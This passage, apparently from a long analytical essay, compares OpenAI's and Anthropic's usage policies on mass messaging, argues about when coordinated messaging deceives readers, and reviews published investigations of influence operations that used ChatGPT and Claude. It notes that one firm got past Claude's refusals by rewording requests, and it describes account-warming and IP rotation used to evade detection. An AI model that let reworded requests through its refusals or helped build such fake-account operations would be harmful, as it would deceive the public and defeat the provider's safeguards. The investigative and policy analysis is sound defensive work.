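Other companies have also written their rules mainly around deception. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI had no clause on political campaigning. It banned misleading claims about democratic processes, and it banned impersonating someone or passing off AI output as purely human work in order to deceive. A campaign could therefore ask Gemini for 300 signed emails. This may help explain why the Democratic National Committee allows its staff to use Gemini but not ChatGPT or Claude, though the party may have had other reasons, such as data security.

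Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and its code of conduct for those customers has forbidden fake accounts and automated inauthentic activity. Meta's 2024 licence terms for Llama, its family of downloadable models, banned fake reviews and other false engagement, and also banned presenting the output as human-written. People who run Llama on their own computers don't send requests to Meta, so Meta would have to learn of violations some other way.

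### Four users under each policy

Suppose four customers each want 300 texts. The first, a campaign, wants versions of a fundraising email to send under its own name. The second, an agency, wants captions for a bike company to post on its own account. The third, another bike company, wants a kit for 300 paid ambassadors, who are real people and own the bike. The fourth wants comments for accounts in the names of people he has made up. The table shows how the policies apply to each customer, and includes Anthropic's 2024 policy to show how much has changed.

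| Request | OpenAI now | Anthropic, from June 2024 | Anthropic, since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed fundraising email in 300 versions | No, even if staff check every version | No, and a single version was also against the rules | Yes, if it is truthful and doesn't conceal its artificial origin |
| 300 product captions for the brand's own account | Yes, unless they are spam or deceive buyers | Yes, on much the same conditions | Yes, on much the same conditions |
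| Kit of 300 captions for paid ambassadors | Yes, though hidden payment may count as deceit | Yes, if the captions didn't mislead buyers | Yes, if the ambassadors disclose their tie to the company |
| 300 comments for invented accounts | No, whether they promote a levy or a bike | No | No |

Every row has the same number of texts. Anthropic's current answers depend on whether someone hides the speaker, the sponsor or the use of AI. OpenAI's depend first on whether the subject is an election, then on deception.

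The third row changes if the ambassadors promote the bus levy. OpenAI would forbid the kit as scaled campaign messaging, even if all 300 captions began with "The campaign is paying me to post this". Anthropic would allow the kit with that disclosure, unless the ambassadors planned to post on TikTok. TikTok bans paid political posts, and Anthropic forbids users to circumvent other platforms' terms.

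Whether a customer in the third row complies depends on what 300 other people write above or below the caption. Anthropic used to penalize users only when it learned that they had violated the policy. Since November it can act if it suspects they may have, and it has added warnings and usage limits to its possible responses, as Rijo points out. An honest bike company could therefore lose access because its request looked like the one in the fourth row. Anthropic does state that triggering one of its automatic blocks is not in itself evidence of a violation.

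## Is hiding the speaker the right place to draw the line?

Anthropic's current policy, the FTC's Endorsement Guides and the British ban on posing as a consumer share an idea. In its strictest form, the idea is that mass messaging is wrong if and only if it hides a fact about the speaker that would change how much weight readers give the message if they knew it.

Under this thesis, hiding such a fact is always enough to make the messages wrong, so a single harmless case of hiding would refute it. The thesis also implies that messages that are open about their speaker are never wrong, however many copies go out. But a campaign that emails 50,000 voters the wrong polling day does wrong even if it signs every email, so the thesis can only apply to messages whose content is acceptable.

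### Words that somebody else wrote

A mayor who gives a moving speech about night buses probably didn't write it. Some of her listeners would be less moved if they knew that an aide had, yet hardly anyone thinks she wrongs them by hiding it. Even a listener who had never heard of speechwriters wouldn't have much of a complaint, so the practice doesn't seem to depend on the usual defence that people know politicians use them. The listener needs to know whether the mayor backs the night-bus levy and will answer for her promises, and she commits herself to both by giving the speech. But if she describes a night she spent waiting for a bus, that must have really happened.

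Ghostwritten op-eds are a little harder to defend. When a local doctor signs an article that an advocacy group drafted, readers may assume that she cared enough to write it herself. They mainly want her professional judgement, and they get it if she has read the article and agrees with it. They can't count on getting it if the group sells the treatment she recommends and pays her to sign, and the payment would matter just as much if she had written the article herself.

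Unpaid supporters who post a campaign's script also hide who wrote the words. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes the political communication researcher Shannon McGregor, who calls enlisting supporters this way "a routine campaign practice". Research on online manipulation treats coordination and inauthenticity as separate properties. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives the examples of authentic activists who coordinate and a lone user with one fake account.

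A supporter who pastes in a campaign's slogan is like a householder who puts a printed sign for a tax levy in her garden. People can tell that she supports the levy, and they don't assume she wrote the sign. The comparison is weaker if the campaign gives each of 300 supporters a different chatty paragraph, because readers could think the supporters wrote those themselves.

### Mrs McIntyre's leaflets

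In April 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax levy at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. She had written them on her home computer. Some carried her name, and others were signed only "CONCERNED PARENTS AND TAX PAYERS". A school official who supported the levy warned her that unsigned leaflets broke state law. She handed out more the next evening. After the levy failed twice and then passed, the same official filed a complaint, and the state elections commission fined her $100.

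In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature violated the First Amendment. The majority observed that writers may fear retaliation, and it also defended anonymity for a writer who is unpopular and doesn't want readers to prejudge her argument. The second case is a difficulty for drawing the line at hiding the speaker, since such a writer leaves out her name precisely because readers would weigh it.

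The best reply is that readers can see that a leaflet is unsigned and decide for themselves how much that matters, a point the Court made by quoting an earlier New York judgment. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that concealing an identity, for example under a totalitarian regime, becomes covert misrepresentation only if the speaker pretends to be somebody else. Ohio had a separate provision against falsely identifying the source of a statement in a ballot campaign, which the Court mentioned but did not rule on.

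So "hides" has to mean giving the audience a false belief, not just leaving an obvious gap. Silence can still do that when people would naturally assume the opposite of the truth, as Priya's readers do when she praises the cargo bike without mentioning her job.

The plural in McIntyre's signature, "CONCERNED PARENTS AND TAX PAYERS", is more troubling than the missing name. A reader might have pictured a committee, but she acted alone, apart from some help from her son and a friend. An Ohio court found that she had not misled the public, and voters then rejected the levy twice, so many taxpayers clearly shared her concern. It would have been different if she had signed 200 leaflets with the names of 200 invented parents.

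The ruling concerns what a state may punish, so it doesn't show that every anonymous campaign is decent or require a platform or an AI provider to help with one. The Court stressed that Ohio's ban reached individuals acting independently with modest resources, and it left open whether a narrower identification rule might be lawful.

### Which hidden facts matter?

Some readers would think less of the nurse's comment if they knew her religion. A campaign that leaves it out wrongs nobody, so a speaker doesn't owe her audience every fact that would affect their judgment. A better test is what the audience has to take on trust to use the message. A shopper who relies on a review has to trust that the writer tried the product. A council that counts letters has to trust that each comes from a different resident, so it cares where the writers live, which usually doesn't matter to the shopper.

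Scholars of astroturfing disagree about which hidden facts define it. For some, a hidden sponsor is enough, so secretly funding a real citizens' movement counts. Others concentrate on fake citizens. *Inauthentic Authenticity*, a review by Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), found 2,120 articles that used the word "astroturfing", only 41 of them devoted to the subject. It proposes judging separately whether the public is real and whether the sponsor is open. Readers who don't know that the citizens are invented misjudge how many people are speaking, and those who don't know about a sponsor may misjudge why.

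An audience might not mind either deception. Overdorf and Schwartz (2020) imagine such a case in *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts*. One person secretly runs both accounts in an online debate to steer the audience away from a harmful belief, such as opposition to vaccines. A suspicious reader analyses the writing style and tells everybody that the two debaters are one person. The others reply that they care about the arguments, not who made them.

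If the audience really doesn't care, the thesis doesn't condemn the puppeteer, because he hid nothing that they would weigh. But people who have already been persuaded are poor judges of whether the deception mattered. Somebody who writes both sides of a debate decides which arguments the losing side never makes. The audience therefore learns nothing from a puppet's surrender, though a real opponent's would show that she had run out of answers. Readers of Plato's dialogues can allow for this weakness because they know that one man wrote all the parts.

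### Ten voices or one?

Suppose a reader has no idea whether the bus levy is a good plan. She assumes that a resident who thinks it over independently will favour it 60% of the time if it is good and 40% of the time if it is bad. One favourable comment then multiplies the odds that the levy is good by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, which takes her from 50% to 60% confidence. After *n* independent comments, all favourable, the odds are

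1.5ⁿ to 1.

For ten comments, that is about 58 to 1, or more than 98% confidence.

If one resident wrote all ten comments, she has only one judgement to go on and should still be at 60%. If he would have written them whether the levy was good or bad, because a campaign was paying him, the comments are not evidence and she should still be at 50%. She can assess the arguments in them, which may be excellent, but the number of names should not change her estimate.

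Real residents read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so ten real comments are weaker evidence than the formula implies. Comments from recruited supporters are weaker still, because a campaign can find ten sincere supporters in any large city, however bad its plan is. If the campaign prompted all ten posts, they are little evidence of the plan's merits. They do show that ten supporters exist, which may be all that a council wants to know. Hidden coordination among real people can therefore mislead readers who take each post as an independent judgement, even when it doesn't mislead an official who only wants to count supportive residents.

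Whether message variants deceive people depends on the names attached to them. If the levy campaign sends thirty versions of an email under its own name to find the best one, recipients will still know that they all come from one speaker. If it puts the same thirty texts under thirty different names, it conceals their common origin. Identical wording would reveal that origin, so the man with 200 accounts has to make the nurse sound tired and the retired driver sound grumpy.

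The word "astroturfing" comes from a dispute about how many people really opposed a tax plan. In 1985, after receiving many letters against his plan to raise taxes on alcohol, the Texas senator Lloyd Bentsen supposedly remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf. As Alloing and colleagues point out, it isn't clear whether the alcohol lobby sent the letters itself, paid others to send them, or wrote them for citizens to sign. If citizens signed them, Bentsen may have had as many real opponents as letters.

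Concealment can also make support look smaller than it is. James Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay argued for the US Constitution under one pseudonym, "Publius", so a reader could mistake three advocates for one. Alloing and colleagues cite one definition under which a group that passes itself off as an individual is astroturfing even if its message is genuine. That definition seems too broad, because sharing a pseudonym didn't exaggerate the Constitution's support.

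It is less certain how much fake voices sway real readers. Alloing and colleagues' review includes work suggesting that an impression of consensus makes people more willing to back a cause or trust a brand. But *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, a research overview, describes a 2026 study by Appel of deceptive networks that Meta had identified. The networks reached 37 million US Facebook users in 2020, but their apparent effect on users' ability to judge facts disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences that existed before exposure. The study did not measure beliefs about how popular an opinion is. A failed deception is still an attempt to deceive, though small effects would be a reason to limit rules that also burden honest campaigns.

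### Bloomberg's paid organisers

Michael Bloomberg's 2020 campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination hired 500 people to post regularly in his support, according to DW's *Twitter suspends Bloomberg supporters ahead of Nevada caucus* (2020). Some were "deputy digital organizers" paid $2,500 a month, according to Daily Dot's *Twitter suspends 70 pro-Bloomberg accounts* (2020). In February, the Los Angeles Times found many accounts posting identical messages and showed them to Twitter, which began suspending 70 accounts (Hussain and Bercovici, *Twitter is suspending 70 pro-Bloomberg accounts, citing ‘platform manipulation’*, 2020). Some owners could regain their accounts by verifying their identities.

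Twitter objected to paid, coordinated amplification, which its rules already forbade, according to Deccan Herald's *Twitter suspends group of 70 pro-Bloomberg accounts over platform manipulation*. The campaign instead defended itself on disclosure, saying in a statement that Frenkel and Alba quoted in the New York Times that it asked all its deputy field organisers to identify themselves on social media as working for Bloomberg.

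If the organisers did as the campaign asked, the thesis gives little reason to condemn them. A reader could see that each was a real person on Bloomberg's payroll, and the identical wording made their common origin even clearer. The posts would have been more convincing and more deceptive if an AI model had rewritten each one. But the statement doesn't establish how many of the 70 identified themselves, and a line in a profile is easy to miss when somebody else shares the post.

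Twitter could have made a better argument based on how posts are counted. Software that ranks topics may count 70 posts as 70 signs of interest, even if the authors' profiles disclose that they are paid. A user who finds Bloomberg's name in a list of popular topics sees the result of the inflated count but not the disclosures. Openly paid posts would then still deceive people who never read them.

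### Rally Forge's teenagers

In 2020 Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, paid the Arizona marketing firm Rally Forge to run an online operation supporting Donald Trump. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Facebook bans marketing firm running troll farm for pro-Trump youth group* (2020), which carried the Washington Post's reporting, the firm paid teenagers, some of them minors, to comment under news stories. They took their lines from a shared online document and earned bonuses if their posts drew more engagement. They used their own accounts as well as fake ones, many with slight variations of their real names. One teenager linked to Turning Point USA's website in his profile, but otherwise nobody disclosed the arrangement.

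The teenagers had instructions to change the wording so that their posts would seem more authentic, according to Ms. Magazine's *Conservative Youth Group Hires Teens*. Twitter suspended accounts for platform manipulation and spam, as it had in Bloomberg's case. Facebook's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour required fake accounts. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, the company objected that the people behind the network had tried to "conceal their identities and coordination". It removed 200 Facebook accounts, 55 pages and 76 Instagram accounts, and permanently banned Rally Forge. It didn't punish Turning Point USA because it couldn't determine how much the group's leaders knew.

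Turning Point Action's field director, Austin Smith, called the work "sincere political activism conducted by real people". The teenagers may well have believed what they posted, but readers who saw two accounts run by the same teenager would count two supporters instead of one. Sincerity also doesn't excuse hiding the pay, any more than it does for influencers.

Sincerity is no defence for Rally Forge's work on behalf of a pro-hunting group. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reply-Guys Go Hunting* (2020) describes an account in the name of Raul Jimenez that posted as a democratic socialist who wanted to abolish the right to bear arms. Another, "Tom Chandler", posted as a conservative Christian and shared posts by Trump. In mid-2019 both began to praise trophy hunting, which neither had mentioned before. The researchers suggest that the firm may have wanted hunting to appear to have support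 from both parties. Two people who disagree about everything else seem unlikely to share a source, so their agreement on hunting looks like better evidence than agreement between two conservatives.

The Observatory found that most of the network's content was fairly standard advocacy. It concluded that platforms may reasonably forbid "secret coordination or unearned amplification", but these are two different complaints. Rally Forge's operation involved secrecy, while Bloomberg's may not have. If "unearned" simply means paid for, it would apply to both operations and to every advert.

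### Is "inauthentic" too vague?

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020) that nobody really knows what the phrase means. She wrote that coordination and authenticity are "not binary states but matters of degree", and that deciding where they begin involves value judgements. She asked how many accounts make a network, and whether misrepresenting one's name, location or financial ties is enough to make an account fake.

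In one of her examples, 14 large Facebook pages that presented themselves as independent published the same articles from the conservative site the Daily Wire at the same time, with the same text. Facebook said this wasn't coordinated inauthentic behaviour because the accounts weren't fake, although it later acknowledged that the pages had broken its rules on sponsored content. On the counting argument, it doesn't matter that the accounts were real. If readers thought the pages reflected 14 separate editorial judgements when there was only one, the pages misled them.

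The platforms don't agree with each other either. Facebook listed the Turning Point operation among its cases of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, but Twitter left it out of its public archive of information operations because the archive covered only campaigns linked to governments (François and Douek, 2021, *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*). Facebook has since narrowed its definition, and Rogers and Righetti (2025) conclude in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?* that some conduct it once covered can now stay up.

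Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* that the concept confuses inauthenticity with the intention to manipulate, and they propose a definition based on that intention instead. Their definition would excuse harmless pseudonyms, but intentions are even harder to detect than fake accounts. And a man who invents 200 residents to support a bus service still gives the council a false count, even if he sincerely believes in the cause.

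Asking what the audience falsely believes answers some of Douek's questions. A false location matters in a letter to a city council but hardly at all in a film review. Two accounts are enough if readers take them for two people. The test still requires a judgment of degree, because a disguise may fool only some readers, and somebody has to decide how many are too many. The FTC's "significant minority" test for undisclosed payments has the same problem.

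It also gives an answer that many people won't like about Douek's best-known example. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok reserved tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa that they didn't intend to attend, and some used fake details. This gave the campaign a false count of its supporters. Douek enjoyed the prank but warned that the rules can't have an exception for good causes, since people will never agree on which causes are good.

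### A flood that hides nothing

Suppose an advocacy group sends the council 20,000 differently worded comments, each headed "Written with AI by the Yes on Buses campaign". Nobody could mistake these for the views of 20,000 residents. But an official who spends two minutes on each will still need 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work, to read them all, and a resident who writes about a broken wheelchair ramp will wait behind them.

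A label solves the problem, as a defender of "only when" can argue, if the 20,000 comments make the same few points. The council can then put them in one pile, read a few and answer the group once. But if a model has put some new detail in each comment, an official who must consider every relevant point still has to look for it. And a label doesn't help at all if the aim is to wear somebody down. *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations* describes groups of accounts that flood a person's posts with replies, and that person would be no better off if every reply named the organisation that sent it.

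Crowding out can also happen in person. If a council has time for 60 speakers and a campaign openly signs up 60 volunteers in the first minute, opponents can't speak. Each volunteer is a resident with as much right to a place as anyone else, so it is hard to say that any of them did wrong. The council's rules are mostly at fault, and the council could fix them by drawing names at random or reserving places for each side.

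The labelled comments differ because one organisation is taking up as much of the officials' time as 20,000 people would be entitled to. If 20,000 residents had each approved a letter, the officials would be just as tired, but nobody would have taken more than a fair share of their attention. The volume condition in California's SB 1159 seems to reflect this distinction. Some platforms also no longer use deception as the only test. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) notes that some later definitions are based on harm, so they include real people who coordinate openly.

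Mass messaging can therefore be a problem even when the speaker is not hidden. That doesn't by itself justify a limit on volume such as OpenAI's, because subscribers can delete a signed campaign email or leave the list. A campaign that sends 300 versions to its own subscribers isn't filling a queue that other people need.

### The version that survives

Mass messaging is wrong if it gives its audience a false belief about who is speaking, how many people are speaking independently or what ties the speakers to the cause, and the audience relies on that belief when it judges the message. Openly labelled messages can also be wrong if they use up attention that other people have an equal claim to. More disclosure wouldn't help in that case, so the remedy is a limit on volume.

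This version allows what the mayor and Mrs McIntyre did. It also allows what Bloomberg's organisers did, to the extent that people who saw the effects of their posts could also see who was paying. It rules out Rally Forge's invented hunters, the duplicate accounts, and the teenagers' undisclosed paid posts from their own accounts. Facebook's definition would not have covered those paid posts without the fake accounts.

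The kit of 300 different captions for 300 unpaid supporters remains a hard case. Every supporter is real and agrees with her caption, so a council that counts supporters gets the right number. But a neighbour who reads ten of the captions may think ten people each came up with their own reason, when one copywriter wrote them all. The campaign could avoid this by giving everybody the same slogan, or by asking supporters for their own reasons and helping only with the spelling. If it asks for 300 variations mainly so that nobody will notice the copywriter, it is hiding one writer behind many names, as the man with 200 accounts does, though on a smaller scale and without inventing anyone.

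## How were marketing firms that ran fake accounts found out?

Most of the marketing firms that AI providers have caught had pasted sales pitches or staff instructions into the model, or had the model run the fake accounts. Investigators could then look for the posts online. A provider would struggle to catch a copywriter who only asked for 300 captions.

OpenAI has published cases like these since May 2024, when it reported banning accounts run by STOIC, an Israeli political campaign firm whose fake commenters wrote mainly about the war in Gaza. It has since reported on more firms in several countries, and many of these firms also did ordinary marketing.

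### Five TikTok channels in the Philippines

*Operation “High Five”* (2025), a report by OpenAI, describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI linked to Comm&Sense, a marketing firm in the Philippines. The users gave ChatGPT social media posts about Philippine politics, especially President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., and asked which themes to use in replies. For each theme, they requested large batches of comments, usually of ten words or fewer, in English or Taglish, a mix of English and Tagalog.

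The comments typically praised Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte, whom some called "Princess Fiona". Beltran reports in *Pro-Marcos Jnr Philippines-originated ChatGPT accounts banned over AI misuse* that memes of Duterte as the ogre princess from the Shrek films had circulated for years. A real Marcos supporter could therefore easily have made the same joke.

The requests described so far closely resemble those of the levy campaigner with her survey panel. But the users also had ChatGPT write sales pitches and statistical summaries of the operation, probably for a current client and any future ones. According to the pitches, the operation had created five TikTok channels to promote the president's agenda. Other prompts described its aim of flooding Facebook comment sections.

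OpenAI's investigators found the five channels, which had started posting around mid-February 2025 and carried the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other TikTok accounts had replied to the videos with ChatGPT-written comments. The investigators found more of these comments on Facebook, under reports by mainstream news outlets that had no apparent connection to the operation.

The pitches revealed the operation and roughly where to look. Only the search outside ChatGPT showed which accounts had posted the comments. OpenAI doesn't explain how it linked the users to Comm&Sense.

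The network posted thousands of comments, but most of those the investigators identified got no likes, replies or shares, and none got more than single digits. Even those few reactions may have come from other fake accounts. On TikTok, the operation was mostly replying to its own videos. Still, somebody who scrolled past many cheerful comments without reacting to any might have thought that Marcos was popular.

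A minority of the texts were ordinary commercial marketing, which OpenAI considered consistent with a PR firm that had several clients.

### When the model runs the accounts

A customer who only wants the model to write comments can avoid mentioning the accounts that will post them, but this is much harder if the model also manages those accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an unnamed commercial operator that ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook and sold "influence-as-a-service" to clients in several countries. Claude wrote the personas' replies and decided whether each one should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, depending on what the client wanted. The operator's requests to Claude therefore showed most of the operation, including the personas' political loyalties and daily behaviour, but not who was ultimately behind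 it. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state campaigns but couldn't confirm a link.

The personas promoted moderate views for or against European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests, according to The Hacker News (2025). A filter for extreme language would probably have found little. Anthropic's investigators used tools that summarise large numbers of conversations, which can reveal a pattern that no single reply would show. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but that figure may include anybody whose post a persona liked, so it is weak evidence of how many people they persuaded.

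BBS Bilisim, a technology company in Istanbul, revealed even more because it used Claude to write the software for its fake accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company sold access to a platform with about 1,000 accounts on X, aimed mainly at Malaysian voters. The software made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and regularly changed their internet addresses. It also had a setting for how many artificial views each target should get. One request was for a million views for the Malaysian prime minister's account.

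Claude refused some of the requests, but the company reworded them and continued. Outside Claude, Anthropic's investigators found a fake news site called "Malaysia Pulse" and a YouTube channel with a single video. The operation's dashboards showed millions of views and likes for one official, but Anthropic couldn't verify those figures, and a firm that sells fake views has a reason to inflate them.

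### Office paperwork

In two cases from 2026, users gave their operations away by asking ChatGPT to help with the paperwork.

One such firm worked for hire in Pakistan, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom Argentinian authorities had arrested as an alleged cult leader. It posted comments in Argentinian Spanish and trolled the local edition of Rolling Stone, which had written about him, by leaving complaints under the magazine's music posts. A user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out someone else's instructions, which called for 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate more instructions on how to make the accounts look convincing, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan.

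Outside evidence came from Facebook, which shows where a page's managers are. The operation's pages posed as Argentinian news outlets, and one gave an editorial address in Argentina, but Facebook listed its managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

The other case probably involved a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments, so it falls between commercial and state activity. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how the Chinese company's staff asked for short comments in the voices of Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills. Many Americans hold that view, and an environmental group might want the same comments for a leaflet.

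However, the staff also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports. Much of the material, such as lifestyle content, Facebook adverts, and tests of different topics and audiences, would fit any social media plan. But the reports also covered backup accounts, invented everyday personas, and ways to keep Facebook from noticing that the accounts worked together. OpenAI then found the comments on X, where most had drawn little or no reaction.

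### Thirty comments under one post

Sometimes a firm's requests to ChatGPT were unremarkable, and the posts it published were better evidence. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) describes DigitSol, a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. Before Ghana's presidential election in December 2024, DigitSol ran a supposed youth initiative, "Empowering Ghana", that backed Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia. The operators regularly asked ChatGPT for sets of 30 short comments praising him.

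Many of the initiative's Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments, all in favour of Bawumia. Under some posts, the investigators found a complete set of 30, which leaves at most two comments that real people might have written. Such a match is strong evidence because two people could easily write the same four-word comment by chance, but wouldn't write the same 30 comments.

In OpenAI's example, a single account posted the whole set. Anyone who read the names would have realized it was fake, but the counter under the post still went up by 30. The initiative's follower count also looked wrong. It had about 900,000 Instagram followers, and 54% of them also followed one account about Australian legislation. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts before the vote, but the website and social media accounts seem to have kept posting until the day after it.

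LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake local news sites. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The requests specified a fixed format, exact character limits, and three or four internal links per article, as an honest agency might when writing web pages for search engines. LKM also had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which was stranger, though an agency with clients in rival parties could have a reason to do that.

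In September 2025, the sites revealed their coordination by publishing almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. They also shared hosting that led back to one operator. The named journalists didn't exist, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted the articles. Anthropic suspects that a customer with a stake in the conflict paid for some of this but couldn't establish who.

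### The same template for a minister and a shop

A Kenyan user who called himself "SHANKI" or "Elkins Marketer" asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts. Some praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. He told Claude to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comments rather than a coordinated campaign. He used the same template, word for word, for retail brands. In one case he had Claude turn a promotional message into tweets that seemed spontaneous, with a link in every fifth one.

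That instruction was very clear, but Anthropic found him through a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic never established his real identity. It also notes that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to push a message, so real people may have posted some of the texts.

Ordinary commercial work in the same account has helped investigators work out what kind of organisation ran it. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes Russian users who wrote scripts for fake African news channels and also produced adverts for a range of Russian companies, including unlicensed gambling sites. OpenAI concluded from this mix of work that the operator was probably a marketing company. It already knew the news channels were fake because it had exposed the same operation in 2024.

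OpenAI also overestimated that operation at first, because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites. The French government agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had used security flaws to add their content without the site owners' knowledge. OpenAI could not have learned this from the requests.

### Influencers who don't exist

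Doublespeed, a San Francisco start-up, openly sells the use of AI-generated influencers. *Doublespeed*, a page by a16z, the venture capital firm that backs the company, advertises "synthetic creator infrastructure" that lets one person do the work of a 30-person team. But the public didn't know which accounts belonged to the company.

A hacker exposed Doublespeed's fake accounts in late 2025. He broke into the system controlling the firm's phone farm, a collection of real smartphones that operate the accounts, and could take over more than 1,000 of the phones, 404 Media reported. He also shared a list of over 400 TikTok accounts. About half were promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were adverts, according to Wilkins in *Hacker Busts Startup Running Huge Web of AI-Generated “Influencers” on Instagram*. An account named Chloe Davis had published about 200 posts in which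 an AI-generated woman promoted a massage roller. Viewers had no way to know that she wasn't real or that the posts were paid promotion.

404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*, which covers a later break-in, reports that Doublespeed also uses AI to post comments. The evidence about its accounts comes from a criminal intrusion, and no AI provider could rely on one for evidence.

Online Risk Labs, a Czech non-profit, found a larger group of probable fakes using the public library of adverts that EU law requires Meta to keep. It studied "partnership ads", which are creators' posts that a brand pays to promote on Meta's platforms, for the shopping site Temu. It concluded that 73 of the 100 creators Temu promoted most were probably fake, according to *Temu spent up to $962 million on ads* (Edwards, 2026). The top creator, "Ya Lili", had 183,000 followers on Instagram. On Facebook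 she went by "Must good" and gave her location as "England, Birmingham, MO, United States".

The figure of 73 is rough. The group's manager estimated that no more than 15–20% were real people, which would mean at least 80 fakes. It is also unclear whether Temu knew. Scammers may have invented the creators to collect its money, in which case Temu was both a sponsor and a victim of the deception. If a model wrote Ya Lili's script about a shower glove, it would have received an ordinary request for product copy.

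### The firms that nobody catches

Providers can publish only the cases they find, and they usually find them because the operator revealed its purpose or because investigators could match the posts. Suppose 100 firms use a model to write for fake accounts, and ten of them also ask it to polish a sales pitch. If the provider catches only those ten, every published case will feature a sales pitch, even though the other 90 firms never asked the model to work on one. Those 90 could include a firm that asks for 50 comments at a time, edits them and never mentions the accounts.

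Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and describes those in its 2026 report as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. The reports don't count the agencies that investigators cleared, so they can't show how often honest firms look suspicious.

Some evidence suggests that many operators escape detection. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that buys fake engagement to test social media platforms, found in its sixth annual evaluation that such engagement was still widely available. Before the 2026 midterms, the New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated influencers who praised Donald Trump, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. Many used the same wording and even the same characters, such as a blonde woman with pigtails on a farm. TikTok attributed the accounts to spammers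 chasing engagement and saw no sign of a covert influence operation. Although the posts were easy to find, nobody could say who had made them.

| Case | Decisive evidence in the requests | Decisive evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| High Five (Comm&Sense) | Sales pitches that described five TikTok channels | The channels, and accounts that had posted the comments |
| Influence-as-a-service | Decisions about what each of 100 personas should like or share | None needed to show that the personas were fake |
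| BBS Bilisim | Software for running about 1,000 fake accounts | A fake news site, which confirmed part of the operation |
| Pakistani contractor for the Rudnev campaign | Instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day | Page managers' locations on Facebook, and matching comments |
| Chinese technology company | Work reports on personas and avoiding detection | Matching posts on X |
| DigitSol | Sets of 30 comments, which proved little alone | Complete sets under single Instagram posts |
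| LKM Company | Opposite slants on the same story, which were only suggestive | Near-identical articles within three minutes, and shared hosting |
| Kenyan marketer | An instruction to make 50 posts look spontaneous | OpenAI's tip, which prompted the investigation |
| Stop News | Adverts for Russian companies, which pointed to a marketing firm | Fake news sites already known from 2024 |
| Doublespeed | None public | A hacker's list of accounts |
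| Temu's creators | None public | Meta's advert library and the creators' profiles, though not proof that Temu knew |

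## Can a provider tell from requests alone whether a disclosure will be made?

A provider usually can't tell, because most disclosures come after the request, as an email footer, a platform's label or a line that a company's lawyer types above a caption. The people who add them don't have to notify the provider, and some never use the model.

Often a provider can't tell from the requests because the people who will post the messages haven't yet decided whether to disclose. When a bike company's marketing team asks for 300 captions for its 300 ambassadors, the ambassadors haven't decided whether to label their posts, and the team may not know what they will do. The provider could only guess. Some of the providers' own rules also depend on what happens after the request. OpenAI forbids "deception about the origin of AI-generated content", but whether readers know that a model wrote something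 depends on how the customer publishes it.

Requests usually don't show whether a disclosure will be made. The main exception is a bot that texts voters directly, since its standing instructions may require it to identify itself. Even then, the disclosure could be in the first message, which a person usually writes.

### Why identical requests defeat any detector

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an estimate. In its odds form, it is

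odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, the share of deceptive users in the whole group. The likelihood ratio is the share of deceptive users who produce the evidence, divided by the share of honest users who produce it. If deceptive users use a phrase nine times as often as honest users, the phrase multiplies the odds by nine. If both groups use it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

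The two customers who each wanted 200 comments on the bus levy sent identical requests, so a detector that sees only the requests has to treat them alike. More generally, if honest and deceptive customers send every kind of request in the same proportions, any rule for flagging requests will flag the same share of each group. Deceivers will then make up the same share of flagged accounts as of all accounts, as if the provider had chosen accounts at random. A more capable model or a human reviewer reading the same text would do no better.

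In practice, requests from honest and deceptive groups surely differ a little. Some operators of fake accounts paste in their sales pitches, as the users behind High Five did, and honest campaigns have no such pitches. A provider therefore needs to know how strong the available clues are and how many deceptive operators leave them.

### An invented example with 10,000 accounts

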